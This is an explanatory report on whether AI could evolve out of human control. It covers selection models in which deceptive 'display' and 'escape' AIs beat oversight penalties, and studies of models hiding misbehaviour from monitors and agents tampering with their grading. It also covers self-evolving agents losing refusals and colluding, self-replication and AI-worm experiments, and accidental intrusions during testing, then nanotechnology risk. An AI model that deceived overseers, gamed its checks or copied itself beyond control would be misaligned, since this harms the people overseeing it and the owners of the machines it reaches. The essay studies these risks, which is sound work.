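Higher fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers a case where a program's fitness is the sum of a part earned by real capability and a part earned by deceiving the people who judge it. Under locking, both parts approach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 2 and deception up to 0.5, the best honest design has a fitness of 2 and the best deceptive one has 2.5. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive design is more than nine times as common after ten generations. It is also just as capable, so its users would see no drop in performance that might alert them.

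The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so that deceptive programs are no worse at designing capable successors. It also leaves out communication between AIs, borrowing of code between lineages, and how AIs respond to what people do. It concludes that the fitness earned by deception reaches its maximum, which does not imply that AIs would deceive as much as possible. If judges deleted every AI they caught lying, selection would favor AIs that lied only as much as they could without being caught.

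Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated measures of performance, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges. He accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the measures. Ofria's test suggests that automation might have a limited effect, since the test was fully automated and the organisms still evolved to behave differently inside it.

### When helping people pays

Butler expected machines to treat people well because machines would need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a model in which each AI either spends some of its resources on a service to people (the "aligned" choice) or spends everything on copying itself (the "self-directed" choice). Each AI inherits a probability of making the aligned choice, and the model does not include what the AI wants.

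Butler's reason is insufficient. If helpful AI makes people more numerous or more capable, and people then maintain all AI alike, the self-directed AIs get the same benefit without helping and outgrow the helpful ones. Helpfulness survives only if people direct their support to the AIs that have helped them.

One way to do this is to choose which systems to repair. Suppose every generation brings a 2% chance of a failure that hits all the copies in a lineage at once, because they share code and hardware. Helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, people restore only the copies that helped, and the lineage cannot restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until its first failure wipes it out, while one that always helps survives but gives up a tenth of its growth in every normal generation. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps 20% of the time, which is the chance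 of failure divided by the share of resources that helping uses. If a lineage can restore itself a little over a fifth as well as people can, the best amount of help falls to zero, however carefully people choose which copies to restore.

People can also restrict the copying of AIs that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited responses to this. Besides aligned and self-directed AIs, there are "display" AIs, which are self-directed but pay to look aligned, and "escape" AIs, which pay to copy themselves outside human control. Let π be the share of its copies that an AI loses when people judge it self-directed, and ε the probability that they misjudge it. Helping costs a share *c* of growth, display costs *c*ᴅ and escape costs *c*ᴇ. Relative to an AI with no costs or penalties, the growth factors are:

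- Self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- Aligned: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- Display: 1 − cᴅ
- Escape: 1 − cᴇ

Take a cost of 10% for helping, 15% for display and 20% for escape, with judges who are wrong 10% of the time. At a penalty of 30%, a self-directed AI has a growth factor of 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73, and an aligned one has 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.873. Display and escape avoid the penalty and stay at 0.85 and 0.80, so aligned AI spreads. The outcome is different if the penalty is much weaker or much stronger:

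| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Severe penalties backfire because the judges sometimes punish aligned AI by mistake, whereas display AI always passes. With these values, aligned AI wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Better judgement would remove the upper limit; if the judges were wrong only 5% of the time, aligned AI would have a growth factor of 0.855 even under a penalty of 100%, just ahead of display AI. But the severity of the penalty matters less than the resources needed to fake help convincingly, because if faking help takes fewer resources than giving it, no penalty can make aligned AI win.

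Faking does occur, though training produced it in the cases that Lo and Zhao cite. When developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system.

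Even real helpfulness may not last after human control ends. Suppose helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, failures are rare, and people stop favouring helpful AI. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AI would then fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. If people keep some preference for helpful AI, the decline can be slow enough to mislead them. In one set of simulations, average helpfulness was still at least 87% one human generation after control ended, although selection was reducing it towards long-run levels between 20% and 48%.

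The numbers in these examples are illustrative because nobody has measured the real costs or error rates. The comparison of the four types leaves out failures and rewards and assumes that display never fails. The wider model assumes that copies act independently and that an AI cannot reason about its own survival. An AI that could do so might plan ways around people's policies rather than depend on selection to produce them.

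### Agents that change with experience

No experiment has yet followed capable AI through many generations of uncontrolled copying. The nearest evidence comes from agents that modify themselves as they work. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave language models mathematical problems and let them either use a coding tool, which lost them 0.7 points, or reason unaided, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

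The agents practised on easy problems and then faced hard ones. Their weights never changed, so they could learn only from the record of past choices and rewards in their prompts. Han and colleagues had trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and the other with rewards for correct answers and for using the tool.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at the start | After five rounds | Correct answers on hard problems, at the start | After five rounds |
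| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on preferences | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on rewards | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the untrained model, but a few rounds of experience undid the training and they finished behind it. The agents had mostly carried a sensible habit too far, since skipping the tool was the right choice on easy problems. This failure of judgement reveals little about their goals.

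Another of the team's experiments comes closer to a conflict of interest. In each round, eight agents decided simultaneously whether to collude, and then all of them saw the results. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. When four colluders were enough, preference training had cut the rate of collusion from 77% to 57% and reward training had cut it to 36%, but the rates then climbed again over three rounds. In one run with reward-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero. The agents moved towards whichever choice left them with more capital, and this was sometimes the choice their trainers wanted. In a separate bargaining game, preference-trained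 agents kept to their assigned roles throughout, so experience does not always undo training.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) examined several ways in which agents change themselves. One coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through real software problems for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies it had learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

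Memory could also mislead agents about what people want. Shao and colleagues gave models invented records of past cases in which a certain response had earned good ratings, then a new case where that response was harmful. A medical agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models made such mistakes. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved well for dozens of rounds until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it was granting refunds it should have refused.

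Another of their tests involved actual selection. A program varied the steps that a group of agents followed and kept the versions that did best on ordinary coding problems. After 20 iterations, the best version refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3% at the start. It made three attempts at each task and picked the best, favoring more detailed answers, which were more dangerous when the request was harmful. Nobody had selected for danger, but the scoring ignored refusals, so selection did nothing to preserve them.

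The same study found that agents reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of trials, and that even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of outside software containing hidden malicious code. The study did not compare this carelessness with the same agents' behavior before they began to change, so these figures cannot show that the changes caused it. The results on refusals do include that comparison, and they show that the agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests, which made them more obedient to whoever was asking. None of the experiments found an agent acquiring an aim of its own.

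## Whether evolving software could spread and survive without human help

Natural selection can shape an AI's goals outside human control only if the AI gets out and keeps reproducing there. Making one copy is not enough. The ecosystem scenario also needs:

- computing power and energy that the programs use without permission
- heritable variation that leaves enough offspring able to copy themselves
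- many generations
- survival against removal, meaning that an average copy leaves more than one successor before somebody deletes it

### Confinement on a simulated machine

The programs in Tierra varied and reproduced for many generations, but they could not leave the simulated computer they ran on. A Tierran program is a string of five-bit numbers that no real processor can run. Ray argued that his organisms were therefore only data outside the simulator, and harmless.

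This argument is sound for Tierra. Mutation could change a program's instructions but not the simulated machine that carried them out. None of that machine's 32 instructions opened a file or sent a message to another computer. Even in the networked version, programs could move only between computers whose owners had installed the simulator.

The argument does not apply to AI agents, because they write commands and programs that run on ordinary computers. Researchers therefore have to restrict what they can do. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) ran evolving programs in a sandbox where they had no network access and could write only to their own directories. A sandbox works only if the program inside cannot find a flaw in it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had started in one.

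### Forty years of viruses and worms

Computer viruses and worms have spread outside laboratories for about forty years without becoming intelligent. They easily meet the requirement for computing power because they run on other people's machines. *The emergence of AI*, a message to the Extropian mailing list (Henson, 2004), quotes press reports about the Slammer worm. In January 2003, Slammer infected about 75,000 computers in ten minutes, with infections doubling every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, had taken 37 minutes to double.

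A worm can spread from one machine to 75,000 in only about 16 doublings. A worm that keeps doubling soon runs out of machines it can infect, and owners who clean a machine often repair the flaw that let the worm in. In contrast, Tierra's reaper kept freeing memory for new programs, so generations could continue indefinitely.

Worms also hardly vary. Computers copy files exactly, and the rare errors usually break the program, as Farmer and Belin noted. Code in modern programming languages also breaks easily. Hintze built a small language model that reproduced by writing out a 1,791-byte program, which then trained the next model. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies, and the 17 with copying errors all failed to reproduce. In one case, the program saved the new model under a garbled name, so the next step could not find it.

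In 2008 Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami (a co-creator of Avida) and the virus researcher Péter Ször argued that malware might one day overcome this limit. Malware writers had mostly changed their programs' appearance to avoid recognition, but not their behaviour. The researchers thought malware could also develop new behaviour through Darwinian evolution and adapt to new defences without its author's help.

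Programmers have so far made nearly all the improvements in malware, so its history is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Intelligence would also have been a disadvantage for most worms. The Slammer worm, for example, spread by sending copies of a short program to as many addresses as possible, and a larger program would have taken longer to send. This history is good evidence that simple worms will not become intelligent by spreading, but much weaker evidence about a worm that carries a language model from the start.

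### Tests of AI models that copy themselves

To copy itself onto a new machine, an AI model has to transfer its weights, the numbers that make it up, along with the software that runs it. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the necessary skills into four groups: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on another computer and staying there. The suite has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the families. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

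Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving fast. The suite tests each skill separately, so a model could do well on most of the tests and still fail to copy itself from start to finish. Using another benchmark, *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including models losing track of earlier information.

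Other researchers have tested the whole process. Pan and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself in 70% of trials. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that result and describes a harder test by Air, Volkov and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Their agents had to break into a server on an isolated network, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The results below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

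| Model directing the attempt | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
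| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so their results measure how well they can copy another model, not whether they can self-replicate. The Qwen models did copy themselves. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked further servers, they succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. At those rates, an unbroken chain of three copies would occur about once in a thousand attempts. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction.

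A low success rate doesn't rule out growth, because a copy can keep trying to replicate. If each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, a copy makes a new one about every 17 hours. Air and colleagues put the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. A copy that lasted that long would make about 14 new ones. If defenders removed each copy after 12 hours, it would make only 0.7 on average, and the population would die out.

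That calculation assumes an endless supply of suitable targets. In the experiment, researchers built each server with one easily exploited flaw and no active defences, and told the agent which server to attack. A real target would also need powerful graphics processors (GPUs) to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, poorly protected servers with these GPUs is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory.

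Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many test environments to "soft jelly" and noted that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous. Watkins, an expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

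In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for powerful hardware. Their worm used a model that fits on one GPU, and copies on machines with a GPU did the reasoning for copies on smaller devices without one. The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, each of which they had set up with known flaws. In 15 runs of seven days each, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations.

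The owners of a network can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the few flaws it was built to use. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its approach separately for each machine, so fixing one flaw would not have been enough. It also ran entirely on captured hardware, so no AI company could cut it off. However, its flexibility came from its AI model's reasoning and did not require inherited differences between copies, so a worm like this could adapt to many kinds of machine without evolving.

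### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman (2026), both researchers at Anthropic, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026 that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They thought defenders would struggle to stop the spread because disabling any one machine would leave the rest running, though the number of copies might take days to double.

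*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) describes the separate experiments on which the warning rests. A model with 9 billion weights got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Another, with 26 billion weights, ran across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In the test of the full copying cycle, the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on an emulated network in four of five trials.

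None of these experiments showed a small model copying itself from one household device to the next. In the full-cycle test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. The devices also accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on success in the real world. They forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate.

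Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He has a point about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 did not run on the devices it reached. But Zhou and Freeman say GLM-5.2 and stronger models can already complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. They said this might be months away only for small models. The business professor Ethan Mollick took the warning as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

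The replicator these experiments suggest would be extremely slow. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports an estimate of 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices with the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one. Even 28 hours is about 12,000 times as long as Slammer took to double. Defenders would have days to respond, at least on devices that somebody monitors, but few people check what their TV box is doing. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic advised preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

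These tests all measure ability, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined inclination by putting 21 AI agents in realistic working environments without telling them to copy themselves. It found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to software for managing a cluster of computers. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand on such a cluster, so this is weak evidence of an inclination to spread. Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. A program without this inclination could still cause harm, because a person can order it to spread.

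### Variation that does not break the program

An AI that copies its weights exactly can spread, but its descendants cannot evolve because they are all identical. Hintze tested whether random changes to the weights would make evolution possible, using tiny models with 10,761 weights. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights with small mutations. The program also contained a table of moves for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones.

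The original table handled half the blocks correctly. Over as many as 5,000 generations, the models that could still reproduce improved to an average of only 57% to 60% and then stalled, while a growing share of offspring could not reproduce at all. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve other populations survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that altered the weights. Because models with this defect had no broken offspring, they took over and evolution stopped.

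A different arrangement, in which the inherited material was again a written program, worked much better. The model made most of its changes in the 64 letters that controlled the game and left the copying instructions mostly intact. Hintze's software picked the best offspring at every step, and the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps. Hintze warns that somebody could instead select a similarly small replicator for its ability to attack a security weakness.

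This method is hard to extend to capable models, because it trains a new model in every generation. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ready-made language models. Training one offspring on two billion tokens of its parent's output took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU. The offspring copied the inherited program well, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Later generations would probably score even lower.

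### Agents made of text files

Leaving the model unchanged and varying only the text that directs it takes fewer resources than other ways of combining intelligence with variation. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, runs agents that could vary in this way. A few text files hold an agent's personality, instructions and memories, and a language model on someone else's computers provides the reasoning. Some writers on AI safety call such an agent a personality self-replicator if it can copy its files to another server and start a second agent there.

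The files that define an agent take up about 50 kilobytes, and the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are more than two million times as large. The table shows how long each would take to send over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second.

| What has to be copied | Size | Sending time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra's ancestor, 80 instructions of five bits | 50 bytes | Less than a millisecond |
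| Text files that define an agent | About 50 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | About 119 gigabytes | 26 hours |
| Model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each | 1 terabyte | 9 days |

Text also tolerates change far better than code, because a language model can usually make sense of an instruction with a wrong or missing word. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents evolved through changes to their instructions alone, although the researchers' software did the copying. Copies can also inherit an agent's notes, and experience can help with copying. In Anthropic's tests, according to Red Code, keeping information from earlier attempts raised one small model's success at setting up devices from about 45% to 84%.

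These agents' main weakness is that they depend on other people's services. The company that runs the model can block their requests, the hosting company can close their servers, and somebody has to pay both. An agent might earn or steal the money, or switch to another company's model. It could also run an open-weight model on captured computers, but they would have to be large enough to run it.

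Because of this dependence, selection among text files could produce agents that are better at raising money or avoiding attention, but not agents much more intelligent than the models they use. The most likely harms are similar to those of ordinary malware, such as fraud, spam and stolen computing time. These harms would become more serious as people improved the models.

### The requirements at the end of 2026

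No single system has met all four requirements, though ordinary malware meets some in the wild and AI systems have met others in tests.

| Requirement | Ordinary viruses and worms | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing without permission | Met in the wild | Met in tests, and in some real intrusions during testing |
| Variation that leaves working offspring | Rare without a programmer | Met in tests, by tiny models and by written instructions |
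| Many generations | Exact copies, so little evolution | Up to 7 for an AI worm, and up to 5,000 for tiny models in a sandbox |
| Survival against removal | Met by some, often with human help | Largely untested |

The real intrusions came about by accident. In addition to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. These incidents show that AI agents can reach real computers that nobody meant them to use. Gaining access is still much easier than installing a lasting copy, let alone founding a population of copies. When Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026, O'Reilly knew of nobody who had spread a self-copying language model in the wild.

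Surviving attempts at removal is the requirement with the least evidence. Air and colleagues' servers had no active defences, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so neither experiment shows how long copies would last if people tried to remove them. Ordinary malware can return after a shutdown. Police in eight countries shut down the Emotet network in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. But criminals rebuilt Emotet, while a population of programs without human help would have to recover by itself.

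It is easier to imagine variation over many generations in agents made of text files than in models that copy their weights. An AI worm with fixed weights could do great damage without evolving, but the danger would be of the kind its makers built, since selection would not gradually change its goals. Evolution in the wild becomes plausible once agents can spend months editing their instructions, paying for or stealing the use of a model, and replacing lost copies. Researchers have shown parts of this separately, but not all of it together.

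Even a population of evolving software that could spread on its own would still need people. The owners of infected computers pay for electricity, replace failed parts and buy new machines, usually without knowing about the infection. Programs can live off that work as parasites, but if people stopped doing it, the machines would fail one after another. To survive without human help, the software would need control of power stations, factories and repair equipment, which it would not gain by copying itself between computers.

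## Whether an indifferent AI would pursue nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology might end software's dependence on people. It is a proposed way to make objects using machines that place atoms or molecules one by one. If those machines could also copy themselves from common materials, an AI would need people only to make the first few, and could then do without miners, electricians and chip factories.

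An AI would have to plan ahead to develop nanotechnology. Almost any goal requires resources, so an indifferent AI that could reason about the future would see the use of molecular machines that could obtain them without anyone's consent. Blind selection would be unlikely to produce such machines, because an unfinished one would not help a program make more copies of itself, and the Avida experiments suggest that evolution rarely produces anything complex unless intermediate steps are rewarded.

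### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler pointed out that programmable molecular machines already exist in living cells, where ribosomes build proteins from coded instructions. He expected engineers to design their own protein machines and use them to build tougher ones out of ceramic, metal or diamond. The last step would be the assembler, a device that holds molecules in position so that they bond exactly where a design requires. He thought assemblers could build almost anything that the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. He expected them within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

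One objection to assemblers was that heat shakes molecules too much for precise work. Drexler answered that the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations, because it checks the copies for errors. Another objection was that evolution would have produced assemblers if they were possible. He replied that evolution proceeds by small changes, and that organisms could not shut down their ribosomes while switching to something better.

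The same reasoning led Drexler to warn that artificial "plants" no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real ones and leave nothing edible. Artificial "bacteria" that ate everything could spread on the wind and turn the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler thought advanced AI might displace people too, and he said of both that winning the competition would not necessarily make them better in any other way.

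Joy took up the warning in 2000 and grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering. He wrote that, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot, organism or nanomachine that copies itself can become many. Runaway copying could at worst bring down the computer networks he had worked on for much of his career, but in these three fields it could do great physical damage. He also feared that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

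Joy was right that self-copying makes organisms, robots and nanomachines harder to contain, but the threats they pose differ greatly. Organisms already copy themselves outdoors. Robots can multiply only if somebody runs the mines and factories that supply their parts, and self-copying nanomachines don't exist. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely by about 2020, largely because a physicist had told him that single-molecule electronics had become practical. But a molecular switch is far simpler than an assembler, and the breakthrough did not come.

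### From proteins to molecular machines

Yudkowsky connected nanotechnology to AI more directly in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He imagined an AI that thinks much faster than people, for which human industry would be far too slow. Once it could predict how proteins fold, it would design proteins that form a crude molecular machine. Commercial laboratories and an unwitting helper would do the initial physical work, and the machine would then build better ones without human help. Yudkowsky guessed that the first stage might take about a week.

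He offered this as an illustration, and in the same chapter he warns that each detail added to a story makes it less probable, even though listeners often find it more convincing. The story also assumes an AI far more intelligent than any chemist, which Yudkowsky thought could arrive suddenly. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When each fission caused, on average, slightly less than one more, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. An AI might cross a similar threshold when each improvement it makes to itself leads to slightly more than one further improvement. The comparison shows how a small change could have a huge effect, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold.

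Yudkowsky also worried that nanotechnology might come first, because tiny, cheap computers would let somebody create an AI by brute force without understanding it, the way natural selection created human intelligence. But even a computer that performed 10²⁵ operations per second, a speed he mentions as the sort of thing people expect of a distant future, would need about 300 million years to complete the 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's evolution anchor.

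### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

The two men debated this in four letters, which a chemistry magazine published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay attached to one another without being gripped.

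Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys, and that biology has never produced silicon crystals or steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would not use enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

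Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's argument about fingers was weak, since Drexler's design did not include them. His point about the list was much stronger, because only experiments could settle it and Drexler had only calculations. The two men disagreed about whether molecular machines could do things that bacteria cannot. Neither disputed that self-copying molecular machines can exist in water, since every bacterium is one.

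### What laboratories have managed

In the 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project to build Drexler's kind of factory out of diamond-like materials. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, describes the project's progress. The plan was to assemble complex structures in bulk by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all the published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. The better version of the tool failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five simulations. A later paper reported that the tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

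Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface, partly because the microscope's tip was hard to restore after damage. The team then moved to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. Work on diamond had largely stopped by the early 2010s.

The team's problem was practical, which matters for Yudkowsky's scenario. They could not see the surface, so they could not have worked out whether the tool had worked just by thinking about which tool was best. A more intelligent experimenter might have chosen silicon sooner or invented a better microscope, but would still have had to build and test it. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people could not speed up the cooling of a sample or the folding of a protein by the same factor, so the week in Yudkowsky's scenario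 looks much too short.

Atomic precision has advanced since then, mainly for electronics. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company in Sydney, reported a processor with 11 quantum bits, based on phosphorus atoms placed in silicon with atomic-scale precision. Making such devices takes large machines and skilled staff. The devices build nothing themselves, and no laboratory has demonstrated an assembler.

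Work on proteins has advanced much further. When Drexler wrote, the best programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some biochemists had little hope of designing new proteins soon. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI that predicts protein structures. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out multi-step reactions.

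People now have much of what the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario needed for its first step, but years later they have not built a nanofactory. This doesn't refute him, because no superhuman intelligence has worked on the problem, but it suggests that predicting how proteins fold was never the main obstacle. Engineers still don't know how to get from a designed enzyme to a programmable machine that builds in harder materials.

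### How fast grey goo could spread

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses "ecophagy" to mean eating the environment. Finney complained on the Extropian list that the title was opaque, but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

Freitas assumed a replicator of 70 million atoms that takes about 100 seconds to copy itself. The carbon in all living things would be enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. If nothing slowed the growth, the time to get there from a single one would be the copying time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total increase in mass:

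t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

That is just over two hours. Replicators would also have to travel, and at wind speed they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, so converting all living matter would release about 5 × 10²³. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. If it warmed by 4°C, it would radiate an extra 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 500 times as much power as humanity uses:

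5 × 10²³ / (9.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and become detectable sooner. In one of Freitas's examples, Earth's average temperature reaches 27°C when the replicators have converted only 0.001% of living matter. They must then slow down, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. If copying released a thousandth as much waste heat, the final doubling could take about 17 minutes without boiling the water in living things, but Freitas knew of no design that was nearly that efficient.

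Peter McCluskey objected that replicators could kill living things without converting them. Killing takes less energy, so he thought destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit allowed, cutting the time from 20 months to two. He also disputed that detection was the hard part, since people detect wildfires and still fail to stop them. Another message to the Extropian list expressed doubt that temperature measurements would reveal replicators scattered thinly over a wide area before they began to multiply. These objections weaken Freitas's reassurance about how much warning people would get, but his basic point still holds. Anything that rebuilds the living world must release heat, and doing so in an afternoon would release enough to cook the organic matter the replicators feed on.

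Others doubt that replicators could outdo living things. *grey goo is unlikely*, a forum post, argues that machines built from rare materials would run short of them outdoors, just as algae often run short of iron. Freitas had found that a shortage of sulphur could slow some designs by a factor of up to 41. Drexler argues that machines can outperform organisms, as jets outfly falcons. But a jet needs a refinery and a runway, while grey goo would have to outcompete bacteria using only what it found around it, as they do.

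Freitas thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to meet so many exacting requirements. He thought they could instead come from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps by evolving designs. The second possibility resembles the worry about evolving software, except that experimenters would first have to build molecular machines that can reproduce.

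### Factories that cannot run loose

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that the benefits of nanotechnology do not require free-living replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), which announced their paper, reports that large-scale molecular manufacturing could work without self-replicating machines. Runaway replicators would still be possible under the laws of physics.

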